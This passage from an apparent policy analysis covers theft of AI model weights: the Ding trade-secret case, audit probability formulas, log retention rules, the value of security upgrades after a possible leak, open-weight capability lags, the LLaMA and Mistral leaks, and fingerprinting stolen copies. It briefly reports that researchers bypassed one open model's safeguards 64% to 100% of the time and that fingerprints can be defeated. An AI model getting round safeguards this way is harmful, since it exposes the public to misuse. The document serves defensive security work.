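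The trial evidence, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material that Ding downloaded to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, more than 21 months after the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected the copying and reported it, but the material had still left the company.

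The first indictment alleged the theft of more than 500 files, and by February 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice was alleging more than 1,000. A regulator should therefore treat the first count from an audit as a minimum.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months for the thefts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The evidence convinced the judge that Ding had taken the material, but it did not establish whom he meant to help.

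A terabyte of weights would be harder for a thief to hide in ordinary traffic than 2,000 pages would be. But an engineer on Model M's training team may copy the weights between machines every week, and each copy appears in the logs as normal work. The logs become much more useful if the developer also records why someone needed a copy and who approved it, as Anthropic planned to do in 2024. At SL2, Model M's developer may well not have recorded this in months 0 to 3.

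### What a clean audit is worth

A simple formula shows how reassuring a clean audit should be. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that someone stole the weights, and let *s* be the chance that the audit would catch a theft if one had occurred. For Model M in month 3, *p* is 5.8%, assuming a leak rate of 2% a month.

An audit can come back clean because a theft happened and the auditors missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or because no theft happened, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *ps*. The chance of theft after a clean audit is the first probability divided by the total:

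*P* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

| Chance that the audit catches a theft (*s*) | Chance of theft after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 2.4% |
| 84% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

If an audit that catches only 20% of thefts finds nothing, the chance that the weights were stolen falls by only about one percentage point, yet the developer could still announce that outside experts had found no evidence of theft. If the law required the developer to show that the chance was no more than 1%, the audit would have to catch at least 84% of thefts. For the whole nine months under SL2, where *p* is 16.5%, it would have to catch 95%.

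The formula's result depends on *p*, which is a guess. If the leak rate were 10% a month, *p* would be 25.9% by month 3, and a clean 60% audit would still leave a 12.3% chance of theft. But a clean result multiplies the odds of theft by 1 − *s* whatever *p* is, so a clean 60% audit reduces them to two-fifths of what they were. A law would therefore do better to set a minimum for *s*, which auditors can at least partly test, than a maximum for the final probability.

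The formula also assumes that auditors always clear a developer that has lost nothing, but in practice they will find things they cannot explain. Suppose they find something unexplained in 10% of cases without a theft and 60% of cases with one. For Model M, such a finding would raise the probability of theft from 5.8% to about 27%. That is easily enough to justify a deeper investigation, but theft would still be less likely than not.

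### How to estimate *s*

Industry statistics are a poor source for *s*. Kutscher reports that victims were the first to detect the malicious activity in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% a year earlier. But Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody detects, so the figure leaves out the thefts nobody noticed, which matter most here.

Drills are a better way to estimate *s*. An outside team copies harmless decoy files of similar size from the developer's systems, and auditors who don't know the details search the logs for the copies. If they find 12 out of 20, the best estimate of *s* is 60%. With so few drills, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. For Model M, that range implies a 1.2% to 3.8% chance of theft after a clean audit.

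Drills held after month 3 would test the developer's logging at that time, which may be much better than its logging in month 1. The developer should therefore hold drills regularly from the time it first stores a model's weights. The outside team can imitate only the methods it knows, so even catching the team every time would be weak evidence that the developer would catch the best intelligence agencies.

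### When some of the records have expired

No audit can find a theft in records that no longer exist. Let *c* be the coverage, meaning the share of the theft risk that falls in periods and places with usable records, and let *d* be the chance that auditors would spot a theft within them. Then

*s* = *c* × *d*.

The share of thefts an audit catches, *s*, cannot exceed the share the logs cover, *c*, however skilled the auditors are. If Model M's developer keeps its logs for 30 days, then when the test result arrives it has records for only the last of the three months. With a constant leak rate, coverage is about one third, so auditors who would catch 60% of thefts with complete records would catch about 20%.

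| Records that survive in month 3 | Coverage | Chance of theft after a clean audit (*d* = 60%) | The same with perfect auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month only | One third | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Last two months | Two thirds | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| All three months | Complete | 2.4% | 0% |

With one month of records, a clean audit by auditors who never missed anything would still leave a greater chance that the weights had been stolen than a clean audit by ordinary auditors with all three months. Delay has the same effect as short retention. If the developer keeps logs for three months and stops automatic deletion on the day of the test result, it saves almost all the records. If it waits a month, it loses the first month's records, and the chance that someone stole the weights before the discovery is 3.6% after a clean audit instead of 2.4%.

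Coverage also varies between sites, and the site with the poorest records probably has the weakest security as well. In the earlier case, one of Model M's five sites has no records for the first two months, so the developer has records for 13 of 15 site-months, or 87%. If all the sites were equally risky, this coverage would give an *s* of 52% and leave a 2.9% chance of theft. If half of the total risk was at the site with missing records, coverage would fall to two thirds and the chance would rise to 3.6%.

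### How long companies have to keep logs

Some existing rules set minimum periods for keeping logs, but they were written for other purposes. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for analysis. In 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in searchable storage and another 18 in cheaper storage. The NIST catalogue from which RAND adapted its SL3 controls requires organisations to keep audit records, but each organisation chooses how long.

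| Rule or practice | What it covers | Minimum period | Would it reach back to month 0 if a model proved dangerous after two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's standard practice in 2023 | Logs of access to email | 30 days | No |
| Common company practice, according to Kutscher | Security logs | 90 days | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates as it operates | Six months | No |
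| Payment card standard | Audit logs | 12 months | No |
| White House memorandum (2021) | Most logs at federal agencies | 30 months in total | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Information about serious incidents | Five years | Only for records already linked to an incident |

The EU Code requires a company to keep, for five years, the information it gathers while tracking and reporting serious incidents. The period runs from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If an engineer found suspicious records from month 1 and saved them in month 3 as part of an incident investigation, the company would have to keep them. If the company's software had deleted the records in month 2, before anyone looked at them, the rule would not have applied.

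The chapter of the Code that the European Commission published asks companies to record information before an incident in case that information disappears. The same reasoning applies to access logs for stored weights, but the Code sets no period for keeping them.

### What a look-back law should require

The test result that starts the hardening deadline should also start the duty to preserve records. That duty should cover logs, backup images and camera footage, and should apply to partners too. Under American law, a government agency can already require communications and cloud providers to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, while it seeks a court order. An AI regulator with a similar power could require a cloud company to keep its records of Model M even if the developer's contract with that company didn't mention them.

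A preservation duty covers only logs that still exist, so the law also needs a minimum retention period that starts when the developer first stores the weights. Twelve months would be enough for Model M but not for a model that turned out to be dangerous after two years. A better rule would require the developer to keep the logs for as long as it has any copy of the weights, and for perhaps a year after deleting the last one. Kutscher similarly advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and to send copies from network devices to central storage.

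The cost should be modest if the rule covers the right records. If Model M's storage systems recorded a million reads a day at 500 bytes each, a year of records would take up about 180 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the space the weights take up. Complete recordings of network traffic would be much larger, but a summary of how much data went where would be enough for most audits. Developers may also depend on partners that charge extra for detailed logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give all customers a minimum standard of logging by default, at no extra charge.

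Keeping access records for years raises serious privacy and security problems. The records reveal a lot about what individual employees do, and European privacy law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The records also show where the weights are and who can reach them, which would help a thief. A statute could reduce both problems by applying the record-keeping duty only to systems that hold weights, restricting who may search the records, and keeping them out of reach of the engineers who handle the weights.

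The auditors should be independent of the people they audit. A security team that searches its own logs may have to report that its own mistake let a thief in. Microsoft left its mistaken explanation uncorrected for six months, four of them after admitting to outside reviewers that the explanation was inaccurate. Under the EU Code, the Model Report must include any available independent security reviews, subject to confidentiality, and companies should have external assurance "as appropriate". But such a review might cover a developer's current defences without checking who read the weights in month 1.

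An auditor who depends on the developer for future work also has a reason to find nothing. The regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and have the developer pay. Auditors would need the original logs, because a developer's summary would include only what its staff thought relevant. They would also need the right to report directly to the regulator. Few firms are likely to have the skills. Each firm that gets access could also leak information, so auditors should work on the developer's premises and take no copies of the logs away.

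Finally, the law should not accept a report that merely found "no evidence" of theft. It should require the auditors to give:

- the share of site-months for which they had complete records, for each kind of record
- the periods and devices for which they had none
- their estimate of *d*, the drills or other evidence behind it, and the range of uncertainty
- separate estimates for outsiders and for staff with authorised access

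The last item matters because a combined figure can hide a low detection rate for one group. Auditors might catch 80% of thefts by outsiders but only 30% of thefts by authorised staff. If the two groups were equally likely to steal Model M, the combined figure would be 55%, and a regulator who saw only that figure might overestimate the audit's chance of catching an insider like Ding.

A site whose audit fell short of the minimum for *s* would remain under the presumption of exposure, probably permanently if its early logs had expired.

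## Does a security upgrade still help if the weights may have leaked?

Model M's developer could reasonably ask why it should spend six months bringing a site up to SL3 if the law may never stop presuming that the weights there have leaked. The futility argument says that it shouldn't:

- nobody can recall a stolen copy
- one copy is enough to do the harm
- someone may already have a copy of Model M
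- so the upgrade is pointless

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from the best state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He finds this pessimism understandable but rejects it. The futility argument is narrower, because people who make it accept that security can work but object that it comes too late.

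The claim about recall is true. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the same point for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although they wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases such models. The other premises are much weaker.

### A possible leak is not a certain one

At a leak rate of 2% a month, the chance that someone has stolen Model M by month 9 is 16.5%. In the other 83.5% of cases, the developer still holds the only copies, and the upgrade protects them as well as it would if no one had suspected a theft. Even at 10% a month, a very pessimistic rate, the weights would still be secret in about four cases out of ten.

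Evidence of a theft would change these figures, but it would usually be evidence of a single theft. Whether the upgrade still helps would then depend on what the thief does with the copy and who else wants one.

### What a second thief adds

Once a thief posts the weights online, later thefts no longer matter. If one thief in four did that, the chance that Model M was public by month 9 would be about 4%. The developer would probably hear about it, as Meta and Mistral did, so the case in which the upgrade is pointless is also the easiest to recognise. A law can release the developer from its duty in that case without releasing every developer that merely fears a theft.

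Most thieves have some reason to keep the weights to themselves. An intelligence agency that published Model M would lose its advantage over rival states and might reveal how it got into the developer's network. A company that stole the weights to improve its own products would not want competitors to have them. A criminal group might sell copies, and buyers could resell them until the weights were almost as widely available as if they had been published. That may take months, though, and some buyers will want exclusive access.

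A second theft adds danger if the first thief keeps the copy private. Suppose each thief independently has a 5% chance of using Model M to attempt a biological attack. A second theft then raises the risk of at least one attempt from 5% to 9.75%, nearly doubling it. The second theft adds little risk only if the first thief was already very likely to attempt an attack. At 90% per thief, it would raise the risk from 90% to 99%.

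The order of thefts matters too, because SL3 stops some thieves and not others. Suppose a leading intelligence agency copied Model M in month 1. SL3 was never meant to stop such an agency, and its government has strong reasons not to release a pathogen that could spread to its own population. An extremist group that bribes an employee in month 11 may have no such restraint, and SL3 should stop this kind of attacker. The group's theft would be almost as dangerous as if the agency had never copied the model, unless the agency loses control of its copy, as the National Security Agency did with its hacking tools.

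### Who can run a stolen model

A thief also needs computers to run the model. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, and conclude that the misuse risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The same holds for a stolen model of similar size.

For Model M the barrier is real but not very high. Its weights fill one terabyte and the best AI chips hold a few hundred gigabytes at most, so a thief needs a server with several chips. These servers are expensive to buy, but a thief can rent one, and the 250-gigabyte compressed version would fit on one or two chips. The cost of running models is also falling. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier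 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices.

Hardware therefore limits the scale of misuse more than it prevents it. A small group that wants help with a pathogen needs one server for a few weeks, while a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs many. An employee who carries the weights out on a disk may have nowhere to run them, which makes the employee more likely to sell them.

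Once someone has removed a model's safeguards, anyone who receives the modified copy needs no skill to remove them. This is one more reason to keep the number of thieves small, since each extra theft is another chance that a capable thief modifies the model and passes it on.

### The upgrade in numbers

We can use the leak-rate formula to measure the upgrade's benefit. Let *r*₁ be the leak rate before the upgrade, *r*₂ the rate after it, and *T* the month when the work finishes. Let *H* be the horizon, the month when open-weight models match Model M's dangerous capability. After *H*, anyone can download the capability, so another theft adds much less danger.

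Without the upgrade, the chance that nobody steals the weights by month *H* is exp(−*r*₁*H*). This equals exp(−*r*₁*T*) × exp(−*r*₁(*H* − *T*)), the chance of getting safely to month *T* times the chance of getting safely through the rest. The upgrade changes only the rate in the second factor, so it lowers the chance of a first theft by

exp(−*r*₁*T*) × [exp(−*r*₂(*H* − *T*)) − exp(−*r*₁(*H* − *T*))].

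For Model M, suppose SL3 cuts the leak rate from 2% to 0.4% a month, the last site reaches it in month 9, and the horizon is month 15. The chance of a theft by month 15 falls from 25.92% to 18.45%, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. If the work finished in month 6, the chance would fall to 14.44%, a drop of 11.5 points. Finishing the same upgrade three months earlier would increase the benefit by about half.

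These figures understate the benefit in one respect, because they count only first thefts. If somebody copied Model M in month 1, the formula gives the upgrade no credit at all for stopping another thief in month 11. The expected number of thefts avoided corrects this. It is

(*r*₁ − *r*₂) × (*H* − *T*) = 0.016 × 6 = 0.096,

or roughly one theft for every ten models like Model M. The number is the same whether or not someone has already stolen the weights. An earlier theft may reduce the harm that a later one adds, but it does not reduce the number of later thefts that the upgrade prevents.

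Both results assume that one theft does not change the chance of the next, but a theft could lower or raise it. If the first thief sells copies, other criminals may buy one instead of breaking in, and the upgrade would prevent fewer thefts than calculated. But a theft also suggests that the site was easy to rob. Suppose the developer thinks the leak rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5% a month, an average of 2.75%. If it learns that someone stole the weights in the first nine months, the higher rate becomes about eight times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 4.5%. The upgrade would then avoid about 0.25 further thefts instead of 0.14, so on this reasoning a confirmed leak is a reason to finish the upgrade.

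The assumed theft rate after the upgrade may be too low. If leading intelligence agencies account for half of the 2%, and SL3 cuts only the other half, by 80%, the rate after the upgrade is 1.2% and the benefit falls from 7.5 points to 3.6. But the thefts SL3 prevents would be by criminals and insiders, and for a model that can help with a biological weapon, those may well be more dangerous than thefts by intelligence agencies.

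### How soon open-weight models catch up

The result depends heavily on the horizon, and there is some evidence about how long that is. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

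AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone, using 70 short tasks and a set of long simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months before it. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. After Z.ai released the stronger GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

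These lags are measured from the closed model's release, so applying them to Model M requires a release date. Suppose its developer began selling access in month 2.

| What the researchers compared | Lag | When open-weight models would match Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Many tests combined (Epoch AI) | 4 months | Month 6 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | Month 6 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months | Month 9 |
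| Index of cyber tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | Months 8 to 9 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | Month 9 |

Even at the fast end of RAND's estimate, Model M's last site would not reach SL3 until month 9. With any of these lags, open-weight models would match Model M by about then. The month 15 horizon used above corresponds to a lag of 13 months, which is long by recent standards.

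A better argument against the full upgrade than the futility argument is that, even if Model M never leaked, anyone might be able to download something just as dangerous by the time M's sites are secure. The next table shows how much the upgrade reduces the chance of a first theft, in percentage points, for different finishing dates and horizons. It assumes a leak rate of 2% before the work is finished and 0.4% afterwards.

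| Work finishes | Horizon: month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Month 6 | 0 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| Month 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Month 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |

The row for month 3.5 represents a developer that moves every copy to an isolated network within two weeks of the discovery, and it assumes that isolation protects the weights as well as SL3 does. Isolation still helps when the horizon is only month 6, while a rebuild that ends in month 9 does not. If open-weight models catch up within a few months, a two-week legal deadline for isolating idle copies is far more useful than a 12-month deadline for SL3.

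Even a short delay can help. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders in April 2026, because the model could build complete software attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI also treats the lag as time to prepare. A thief who published a copy of Mythos Preview in May would have ended the head start soon after it began.

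### Why an average may mislead about one dangerous skill

Model M's capability threshold is about help with a biological weapon, and an average over mathematics, programming and general knowledge may be a poor measure of that. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current AI systems "jagged" because a system can do very well at hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be used to infer other capabilities.

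A benchmark index could mislead a regulator about whether a model's weights are still worth protecting. Six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated open-weight version of its R1 model. The two are almost level on Epoch AI's index, at 143.4 for Opus 4 and 142.2 for R1, well within the margin of error. A regulator that relied on the index would have concluded that protecting Opus 4 was pointless after less than a week. But the index doesn't show whether R1 was equally useful to someone building a weapon. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which also compares the two models, cautions that such benchmarks do not line up exactly with Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk.

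The gap for a single skill can be much wider than the average. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running their own code on the target, on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is far behind at one hacking task can still be dangerous at another.

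A wide gap in one skill can close quickly if a developer trains for that skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, about a month after Kimi K3 appeared. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same set of Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview was less than five months old when GLM-5.3 came out, so the ability to build complete attacks, perhaps the most worrying skill tested, had spread in less time than the six to seven months that Barry found for cyber tests in general.

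It is uncertain whether pathogen skills would spread as fast. Many customers pay for a model that finds software flaws, but hardly any pay for one that designs pathogens, so fewer companies have a commercial reason to train for pathogen design deliberately. Distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may not supply the skill either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at attacks. That would make sense if the closed models refused to answer the most important questions, since a company cannot train on answers it doesn't get. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports work by the organisation SaferAI that puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on both biology and hacking.

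Open-weight developers might also choose not to publish a dangerous model, which would push the horizon back. Tse and colleagues recommend that these developers act on warning signs earlier than closed-model developers do, because they cannot correct a release afterwards. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, bypassed those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

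The measured lags are also limited because researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, as the online analysis *How far behind are open models?* explains. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after its September 2024 release, but nobody could have known that figure in advance. The model that matters here is at the frontier and has no open-weight equal, so its lag cannot be measured yet. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag applies to a score of 51, and how long open models will take to reach 60 is still unknown.

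Earlier lags varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, cited by the Centre for Future Generations, ranged from five to 22 months depending on the task. *How far behind are open models* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true average lag were eight months instead of four, open-weight models would match Model M in month 10, and an upgrade finished in month 9 could help for one month.

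A developer deciding in month 3 therefore has to forecast the horizon for one skill, with a plausible range from about month 6 to month 24. If the upgrade is expensive, the developer may be tempted to choose the early end. The EU's Code of Practice exempts models that are less capable than an open-weight model. The evidence suggests that regulators should apply this exemption to the dangerous skill itself, after testing both models on it. They should also wait until the open-weight model exists, because a forecast that one will appear soon is too uncertain to justify leaving Model M under SL2.

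### Is the effort better spent on the next model?

The most practical objection to the upgrade is that engineers who spend six months on Model M's old sites are not protecting its successor, which will probably be more capable and will take longer for open-weight models to match. Brundage points out that even if some weights aren't worth protecting, others always will be, for example because they cost billions of dollars to train or perform very sensitive tasks.

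Often there is no conflict, because the successor will use the same sites. If the developer stores the successor in month 9, on sites that have just reached SL3, the chance of theft over the next 15 months falls from 25.9% to 5.8%. That reduction of 20 percentage points compares with 7.5 for Model M. Even if open-weight models caught up with the successor after six months, the reduction would be almost 9 points. On these figures, most of the benefit of hardening Model M's sites goes to later models, whether or not Model M has leaked.

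Protecting Model M conflicts with protecting its successor when the developer will store the successor at a different site. Suppose the developer will save the successor in month 9 at a new data centre, and its security team needs six months to harden each group of sites and can work on only one group at a time. The team can harden Model M's sites from month 3 to month 9 and finish the new data centre by month 15, or it can harden the new data centre first and then return to Model M's sites. The table gives the expected number of thefts avoided across both models, using the same leak rates as before. Each model's horizon starts in the month the developer first stored it.

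| Horizon | Model M's sites first | New data centre first |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 12 months | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 15 months | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 24 months | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If open-weight models catch up quickly, the objectors are right and the team should prepare the new data centre first. Doing so protects the successor from its first day, whereas Model M's sites would reach SL3 when the model's capability was already public or about to be. If the horizon is 15 months or longer, the two orders avoid the same number of thefts, so the choice depends on which theft would be worse. A more capable successor is usually a reason to prepare the new data centre first.

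In some cases the team should secure Model M first. The successor may be a coding model that cannot help with pathogens, or it may be a year away, or the company may cancel it. The dangerous skill may also be one that no open-weight developer is close to matching, which would make Model M the main source of the danger for a long time. A developer that argues for securing the next model first should have to show that it is securing that model's site, because otherwise it could use that argument to avoid protecting either one.

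The developer faces this choice only for the slow work. It could isolate Model M's idle copies in the first two weeks and then send its engineers to the new data centre. If it cannot spare engineers for Model M's remaining sites, it can take the model off those sites, as it would after a missed deadline. The delay would then cost the developer sales, but the weights would stay protected.

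## What can be required when a copy may be in other hands?

A company can replace a lost password or encryption key so that the old one stops working. Microsoft could shut out the group that held its signing key by refusing every pass signed with it. A stolen copy of Model M doesn't need anyone's acceptance to run, so it would keep working whatever its developer changed. RAND called planning for a theft important but left it outside its 2024 report, and the laws now in force require little more than reporting the theft. A law could also require steps to slow the spread of more copies and prepare the people who would have to deal with misuse.

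### Two models that got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a link to the whole package appeared a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so no central server holds it. Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub. According to CyberScoop, somebody asked for a torrent link on the GitHub page of Meta's research group.

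Meta responded with takedown requests. In one dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. GitHub removed it along with the versions other users had made, 403 repositories in all. The torrents had no operator who could remove them. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available to anyone in the world, and asked how many researchers had received the weights and what Meta had done to track the copies. If Meta had been required to notify the government, officials would have had those answers in March.

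Copyright is also a doubtful basis for removing weights. A template reply to Meta's notice, posted on GitHub, argued that nobody can own a model trained on public data because it is a product of computation. A statute could avoid this question by allowing dangerous files to be removed regardless of who owns them.

The Mistral leak went differently. In late January 2024 a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b, and a link reached 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch apparently didn't demand its removal, but commented on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". In the thread that followed, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*,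 users asked for the uncompressed version, and someone else had already converted the leaked file into one.

Mistral could joke about its leak because it had better models on the way. It could still have cut off the customer responsible, and a watermark unique to each customer would have shown which one it was. Meta could refuse new applicants and press websites to delete copies. Neither company could do anything about people who had already downloaded the files.

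### Confidential notice to the government

A confidential notice should come first because it takes little effort and is useful even if no theft occurred. The leaders and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among the priorities considered, and they ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness.

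Once the law presumes exposure, or an audit finds signs of a theft, a useful notice about Model M would contain:

- where the weights were stored, from when, and under what protection
- what the model can do, with the test results
- the size and checksum of each saved version (a checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does)
- any secret questions that would help to identify a copy

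Officials can use this list in ways the developer cannot. They may already know of weights for sale on a criminal market, or of an intruder who has also broken into another AI company. The top priority in the same ranking was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. If a state already has Model M, deterrence is too late to prevent the theft, but the threat of a response might still discourage that state from passing the model on.

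A notice is useful only if the office that receives it has a plan for handling it. Collecting these notices also makes the office a target, so the secret questions and storage details should go in a separate file that only a few officials can open.

### Warning defenders and giving them access

Who needs a warning depends on what the model can do. Model M can help someone build a biological weapon, so the people to warn are public health agencies, hospitals and DNA-synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order and can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. If it found software flaws instead, the warning would go to the maintainers of widely used software.

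Access to the model helps software maintainers much more than a bare warning, which gives them very little to act on because they already know that attackers look for flaws. Such access helped when Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find, and Gekker and colleagues note that cost, distribution and a lack of staff can delay security measures even where a fix exists. Defenders should therefore get access as soon as the developer finds the danger, because waiting for the end of a look-back audit would use up the weeks they need for repairs.

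Early access helps less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The best place to use it is at DNA-synthesis firms. The developer could use Model M to check whether the firms' screening would catch the orders that the model might lead someone to place, then tell the firms only what to correct, so that they never handled the dangerous answers.

Hospitals could do little with a warning that someone may have a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens, and most such warnings would be false alarms. It makes more sense to tell public health agencies, which can quietly check their stocks of medicines and their systems for detecting unusual disease. They can alert hospitals if something specific turns up.

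Defenders should use the model on the developer's computers rather than receive the weights. The LLaMA and Mistral weights both leaked after their developers gave complete files to outsiders. Remote access can also be breached, as when a group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, but the developer can close an account.

### Can a test recognise a stolen copy?

If investigators have both models' weight files, they can compare them directly. More often they can only query the suspect model over the internet and study its answers. Developers can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, a hidden pattern of answers that only their model should give. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after tests of this kind helped show that they had derived it from another group's model without proper credit.

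The most impressive recent results come from Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*. They spread a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. A secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. The developer can choose the key so that the model already gives about half of the required answers, and then edits the weights slightly to change the other half. The 192 bits form 24 blocks, 8 for the signature and 16 spare. If a copy gets *e* blocks wrong and leaves *r* blocks unreadable, the tester can still recover the signature as long as

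2*e* + *r* ≤ 16.

A copy could therefore get a third of the blocks wrong and still give itself away.

Hong and colleagues put a signature in three open-weight models, then altered the copies as a thief might, by training them further, merging them with other models, deleting some weights and compressing them. They recovered the signature every time. Older fingerprints did much worse. One survived eight of nine rounds of further training but scored 0% after every merger. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers were testing their own method, so it would be good for another group to repeat the work on a large model.

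Other studies report mixed results. In *KinGuard* (2026), further training completely erased one common fingerprint and made another unreliable, while the study's own method still worked. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept their fingerprints after further training. Compression did more damage in *SIF* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text. The match rate was 0.89 when each number was stored in 8 bits, but 0.49 with 4 bits. *FPEdit* (2025) found that when a fingerprinted model is merged with another, the fingerprint weakens as the other model's share grows.

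These experiments mostly imitate what ordinary users do to models, and a thief who expects a test would be harder to catch. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a determined host could defeat most of the ten schemes they examined. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a host is running a copy, but a negative result does not rule it out.

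If Model M's developer planted a fingerprint in month 4, a copy stolen in month 1 would not have it. A law that relies on fingerprints must therefore require developers to plant them before first storing the finished weights. It could also require a different signature for each site or partner, which would show where a leaked copy came from. The developer has to register the secret key with a trusted third party in advance, because someone free to choose the key after seeing a model's answers could make almost any model appear to be a copy.

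For a model without a fingerprint, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test that needs no preparation. It uses the developer's record of its training data, including the order in which the data were used, to check whether a suspect model was trained independently. An outside examiner could work from a part of the record the developer is willing to share, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test requires either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several models, so it suits one serious suspicion better than a routine search.

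### Duties on cloud companies

Tests of this kind cannot detect a stolen model that only the thief can query. But many thieves would have to rent computers to run Model M, and the company that owns those computers is better placed to notice it. The company's easiest check would be to compare stored files with the checksums in the developer's notice. This would catch an exact copy, but converting or compressing the weights changes the checksum, as it would have with the converted Mistral file.

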